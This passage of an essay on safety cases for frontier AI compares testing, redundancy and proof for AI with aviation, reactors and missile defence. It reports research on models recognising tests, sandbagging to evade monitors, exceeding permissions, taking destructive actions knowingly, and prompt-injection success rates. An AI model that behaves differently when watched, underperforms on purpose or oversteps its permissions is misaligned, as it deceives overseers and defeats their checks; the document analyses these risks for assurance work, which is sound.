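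AI researchers can reply that their hazards are new. Engineers have decades of accident reports about engines, but nobody has seen a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which an engine cannot do. OpenAI expects difficulty for a similar reason, the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Feakins and colleagues partly agree. They expect mathematical proof and many other quantitative methods to be hard to apply to such systems, but they do not think novelty excuses a developer from listing hazards and assigning responsibility for them.

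The critics are right on that point, and developers have been moving towards their position. OpenAI's guidelines now apply before and during training. In its August argument, Anthropic examines how it trained its models, treats internal use separately from customer use, and claims to have considered enough threats. But that claim is much harder to support for a frontier model than for a reactor, whose operators know roughly what it can do. The criticism about context has had less effect. These documents still concentrate on catastrophes and leave everyday harms to others.

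### Who can reject a case

Some critics doubt that safety cases will improve what companies do. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies should publish risk reports instead. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thought that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His view is close to Leveson's objection and to Haddon-Cave's proposal for "risk cases". Anthropic calls its documents risk reports but still argues in them that risk is low. It has also raised its own risk rating, which suggests that it was not only seeking reassurance.

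OpenAI says its new requirements have slowed its releases, and that it has paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company's safety process therefore affects its decisions, even when that causes delays. It is unclear how much the safety cases contributed, because OpenAI introduced them together with other requirements after its models caused a security incident in July.

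The larger difference from older industries is who decides whether a system goes into use. At Sizewell B, inspectors could refuse consent until the operator's case satisfied them. METR cannot stop a release, though it can publish its disagreement when its contract allows.

Governments have begun to require parts of a safety case. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. In it, the companies must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These elements make up most of an assurance case, where such conditions are called defeaters. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

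California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish their safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks, but they do not have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI uses one governance framework for both sets of rules. It covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight.

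OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed stricter requirements. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want shared limits on capability and would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits. They would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

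## Testing, redundancy and proof applied to AI systems

Most of the evidence in a safety case for an AI system is of the kinds engineers already use for aircraft and reactors, but AI changes how much each kind can show. Testing, for example, takes far fewer resources, but the operational profile is much harder to know.

### What a billion requests a day requires

If a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one request in a million and receives a billion requests a day, it will give about 1,000 such answers a day. That volume is realistic, since *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people query language models billions of times daily.

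The zero-failure formula gives the number of clean tests needed to support a lower rate with 99 per cent confidence:

| Harms the developer will accept | Rate per request | Tests with no failure | Time at a billion a day | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 7 minutes | $46,000 |
| 1 a day | 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 4.6 days | $46 million |
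| 1 a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.7 trillion | 4.6 years | $17 billion |

One cent is a rough guess for a short question, and a long task for an agent costs far more, but a large developer can easily afford the tests in the first row and could manage those in the second. By comparison, an airliner's manufacturer would need 525,000 years of testing to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A request is a much smaller unit than an hour of flight, but the number of tests is no longer the obstacle for the AI developer.

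AI systems can be tested on this scale because thousands of copies of a model can run side by side, and each new conversation starts from the same state. Requests are therefore separate trials, like demands on a protection system that resets itself after each one. This does not hold for agents that work for days or keep notes between tasks. Any number of short tests could miss a fault that builds up slowly, as they would have missed the Patriot's clock error.

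### Measuring failures that have not happened

A conventional program either passes a test or fails it, but a language model can respond differently each time it gets the same request, because it calculates a probability for every possible next word and then picks one. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

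Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, but the model's own probabilities offer a shortcut. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make a version that misbehaves often. They sample from that version and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts as

(probability that the original model writes it) ÷ (probability that the altered version writes it).

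Suppose an altered version of a model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, testers who took 500 ordinary samples would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

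That gives the rate for one request, but developers also need to know about requests that nobody has sent yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chance of a harmful answer from the most dangerous request rises in a regular pattern as the number of requests grows, so a developer can forecast it before seeing any harmful answers. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by another third, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests has a chance of about one in 460, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about one in 60.

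Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten most dangerous requests in each sample. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the worst request, 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

This is better than any comparable method for conventional software, where growth models need failure data. But a factor of ten is the difference between 1,000 harms a day and 10,000. Jones and colleagues also tested the trend over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests spans six. They assumed future requests would resemble the sample, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

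### Why clean tests may not carry over

Gusts hit an airliner by chance, but some of a model's users deliberately look for requests that defeat its safeguards. Suppose ordinary requests produce harm once in ten million, while one odd wording produces it once in 100. If testers sample ordinary traffic before anyone discovers the wording, they will more likely than not complete 4.6 million tests without harm. Once one request in 10,000 uses the wording, the overall rate of harm is 11 times what it was. Such differences between wordings are realistic, since Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

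Attackers can also keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of these attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. The success rate fell about 18-fold, but about one attack in 480 still worked. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 330 attempts.

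The oracle, which judges whether each answer is harmful, is another weak point. Nobody can read 4.6 million answers, so developers usually have another model grade them. The grader's random mistakes matter little. If it misses one harmful answer in five, the testers need a quarter more tests, and if it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, people have about 460 false alarms to check. But if the grader never recognises a certain kind of harm, no number of tests will reveal it.

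Language models used as graders share mistakes with the models they grade. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used leading models to mark other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. Human answer keys also have faults. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in a study got wrong, and attributed some of the models' agreement to flaws in the test.

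### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and fully limited pollution only during those tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

For over a year, developers have reported signs that models can tell when they are being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from three sets of scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often written that it was in a test, and probably knew it at other times too. In June 2026 Anthropic called the rates at which Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests, or reasoned about its grading, "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported significantly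 more written remarks of this kind from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It measures metagaming in the model's written reasoning, but has warned that the signs may not stay visible there as training continues. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

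These findings make good results hard to interpret. In one test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be that much better behaved, but a model that had learned to recognise such tests could get the same score. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

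The more often a model recognises tests, the more testing can underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves on one real task in 10,000 but never on a test it recognises. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, it will misbehave on one test in a million, and testers will underestimate the real rate by a factor of 100. If it recognises all of them, testing provides no evidence about this behaviour.

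Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and monitors flagged about half as many serious problems as with the previous model. This comparison is probably better evidence than a perfect score on an invented scenario, but some problems remained, and monitors can miss problems.

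Testing can therefore show more about harms that ordinary users cause by accident and that a grader can easily recognise. What it can show about deliberate misuse depends on whether the testers are as inventive as the attackers. It can show less about a model that behaves differently under test than about a flight-control program, which cannot detect that it is on a test rig unless somebody programs it to.

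### Task failures and catastrophes

Published failure rates for AI agents are far worse than the figures in aviation. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permission 48 per cent of the time, and about one in 480 hidden-instruction attacks succeeded even against GPT-6 Astra. *Safety cases for frontier AI* illustrates a safety objective with an annual chance of less than one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

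Failure rates on tests of whether agents exceed their permissions greatly overstate the risk of catastrophe. An agent that exceeds its permissions may only change a file it should have left alone. To cause a catastrophe, a model also needs the ability to do so, access to something dangerous, safeguards that fail, and enough time before anyone stops it.

However, halving those rates might not halve that risk. With cars, minor injuries and deaths both come from collisions, so a large fall in injuries is some evidence that deaths have fallen too. Nobody knows how the rates measured in AI tests relate to the risk of catastrophe, or whether they relate at all. A catastrophe might come from behaviour that none of these tests would provoke.

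Tests that are easy to run do not help much with the illustrative objective. It covers everything that people do with a model in a year, so supporting it directly with 99 per cent confidence would take 46 million years of use without a catastrophe. Running more copies in a laboratory counts towards this total only if the laboratory reproduces the dangerous opportunities in the outside world. The old limit on what testing can show still applies in full to catastrophes, so developers have to rely on other arguments, such as that the model is unable to cause one.

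### Do different models make different mistakes?

AI companies use redundancy heavily. One model monitors another, several models vote on an answer, or one writes a program and another checks it for faults. All of these methods work best if the models fail on different inputs.

Researchers have now measured this on a far larger scale than anyone could with human programmers. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers, 400 times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems.

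| Measurement | If errors were random or independent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that are both wrong give the same answer (71 models) | 33% | 60% |
| The same, with more answers to choose from (349 models) | 13% | 42% |
| A vote of three leading judges is wrong | about 2% | 7% |
| Share of the possible gain from a vote of five programs | 100% | 44% |

The first two rows slightly exaggerate the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even independent models would often choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. Pairs among their 38 models still shared more errors than chance would explain. This excess was about half as large for the pairs whose patterns of writing on unrelated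 topics differed most as for the pairs whose patterns were most similar, so choosing dissimilar models helps but does not make their errors independent.

Voting among models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other, so they often outvoted those that were right.

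For AI-written programs, voting among five versions raised the average share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues found that using different models mattered much more than using different programming languages. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also found gains that depended on the specification, the language and how the programs were generated. These results are similar to those Knight and Leveson got with students, and to those from the later repetition of their experiment with agents.

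More worryingly, better models seem to share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for models from the same company or with the same design. The three leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' study were each right about 92 per cent of the time, but two of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Statistically, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

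Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, because the questions that good models still get wrong are the hardest ones, or ones whose answer key is wrong. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard weaker models found each question, the correlation on this test hardly changed. More independence also does not always mean fewer mistakes. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones doubled the number of effectively independent judges, but the larger group's vote was less accurate than that of the best three.

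Buying the models from different companies is no guarantee either. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that standards for independent checking look at whether the checker has separate staff, management and money. Two companies can meet all those conditions and still train their models on much the same public data. He proposes measuring the overlap directly, with the ratio

(share of the builder's own faults that the checker misses) ÷ (share of independently planted faults that it misses).

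Suppose a model puts a serious fault in one program in 100, and a checker misses one planted fault in ten. If the checker misses the model's own faults at the same rate, a serious fault gets past it in one program in 1,000. If it misses them five times as often, it misses half of them, and a serious fault gets past it in one program in 200. Developers can measure the ratio between the two miss rates before relying on a checker, though only for the kinds of fault they know how to recognise.

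Redundancy therefore has much the same limit as before, and the limit may get tighter as models improve. The best way around it is still to back up a complex system with something simple and different in kind. For example, if an agent's account has no permission to move money, preventing theft does not depend on a second model detecting it. Ghanem likewise argues that automatic code analysers and proofs provide real independence, but only for the kinds of fault they cover.

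### What anyone can prove about a neural network

A neural network is in one way well suited to proof, because it consists of known numbers and simple arithmetic, and a verifier can work with exactly the network that will go into service. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues applied a tool called Reluplex to small networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for unmanned aircraft. For most of these networks they proved, for example, that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never indicates that the way is clear.

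Each of those networks had 300 units. A unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. That gives two cases per unit and 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex ruled out most of them in large groups, but the problem becomes much harder as networks grow. Later tools save time by calculating safe upper and lower limits for each unit. They have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but some language models have about a trillion.

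Size may turn out to be the lesser difficulty, given how quickly AI has reduced the cost of other proofs. What those tools usually prove about an image classifier is

for every image *x* that differs from *x*₀ by at most ε in each pixel, the label of *x* is the label of *x*₀.

This property is useful, but it covers only slight changes to one picture. It does not establish that the original label was right, or what happens with a picture of something else. For a language model, people want a property more like "never helps anyone to make a weapon", which nobody can write as a condition on strings of text. The same paragraph of chemistry may be harmless if a student reads it but dangerous if the reader already has the other steps. Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one created without explicit consideration of the system that will eventually contain it, so its developers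 do not know which specification they would need.

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a way round part of this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

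A proof can cover an AI system's output instead of the network. An untrusted AI system could propose a plan for running the chemical reactor described earlier, together with a proof that the temperature will stay below its limit. A small trusted program would check the proof, and a simple controller would take over if the proof failed the check. This has the same form as a complex channel with a simple backup, and it makes good use of AI's new ability to write proofs. The proof can also guarantee only that the probability of harm stays below a limit.

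Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such proofs will at best cover rough approximations of how an AI system behaves in the physical world, over short periods. A proof would not have prevented the A300's displays from failing, because the designers' model of how the aircraft could move was wrong. Engineers can describe a reactor well enough for many purposes, but no equations describe what a person will do after a month of conversations with a chatbot, or every way to misuse a new piece of software.

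The proposal therefore looks most promising for AI systems with a narrow job in a well-understood setting, and for the software around a general-purpose model. A proof that an agent cannot leave its test environment would cover the code that confines it, whatever the agent tried, as long as the model of the hardware was right. Proofs of this kind are much less limited than they were in 1985. For the broad behaviour of a frontier model, the lack of a specification is at least as serious a problem as it was for missile defence, where people could agree on what counted as a hit.

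### Billions of requests, but a new model every few months

A model that handles a billion requests a day accumulates more operating experience in a week than most safety-critical programs do in their lifetimes. If it runs for three days, or three billion requests, without a certain kind of harm, the zero-failure formula gives 95 per cent confidence that the harm occurs in fewer than one in a billion requests.

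However, somebody has to notice each failure for it to enter the record. People complain about a wrong answer or a deleted file, but someone who got help with a weapon will not report it. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for customers, which should make the record more complete. But OpenAI also has evidence that Astra can sometimes evade monitors, so the absence of an alarm is less reassuring.

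The record of use also belongs to a model that newer ones soon supersede. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. Mythos 5 followed in June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared on 24 July. After August the company released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. An assessor who counted only use of the current version would rarely have more than a few months of evidence.

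Two months of use provides plenty of evidence about common harms, and developers can see within days whether a new model causes more of them than the last. For a harm that might happen once in ten years, two months without it barely changes the estimate of its likelihood. Older models' records add less evidence than earlier versions' records would for conventional software, because further training can change a network's behaviour in ways that a line-by-line comparison of the two versions can't reveal.

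### Parnas's six properties

Parnas's reasons for distrusting missile-defence software are a useful checklist for assessing a frontier AI system, because both kinds of system must handle adversaries and situations that nobody can list in advance.

| Obstacle for missile defence | The same obstacle for a frontier AI system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown targets | Users can ask for anything, and some try to defeat the safeguards, but developers see real requests every day | Similar, but easier to learn about |
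| Unpredictable surviving hardware | The model runs in data centres with spare capacity, though customers connect it to tools its developer has never seen | Easier |
| No realistic test | Testers can reproduce everyday use but not a catastrophe, and the model may recognise a test | Easier for everyday harm, possibly harder for catastrophe |
| No time for repair | Developers can withdraw or retrain a model after most failures, but cannot undo an irreversible one | Easier for most failures |
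| Hard deadlines | A late answer rarely matters, but people must be able to stop an agent before it does serious damage | Easier |
| Changing parts | Developers replace models every few months, and customers change the tools and instructions around them | At least as hard |

The comparison favours AI on most rows, as long as people survive the first serious failure and learn from it. Unlike missile defence, most AI applications do not have to work the first time, and their developers can correct them in use.

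AI developers also have some advantages that the missile programme lacked. They can easily repeat a test a million times. They can also examine and alter the model's internal activity, which is how Angell and colleagues measured such rare answers. Anthropic used this kind of access on Mythos 5 and found signs that, while the model was taking some destructive actions, it was aware that they were transgressive. Researchers can read every number in a network but understand only some of what the numbers do, so failing to find a harmful aim is much weaker evidence than finding one.

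The other advantage is gradual release. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, then limited that use for an initial period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. Suppose a model causes harm once in a million requests and starts with a million requests a day. The developer can expect about one harm on the first day, and can stop the release then, before it reaches a billion requests a day and causes about 1,000 harms daily.

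This works for failures that occur at a steady rate and get noticed. It works less well if the early users are trusted employees and the attackers arrive later. It may not work at all for a model that would misbehave only when it had access to something worth taking, because the early stages of a careful release are designed to withhold that access.
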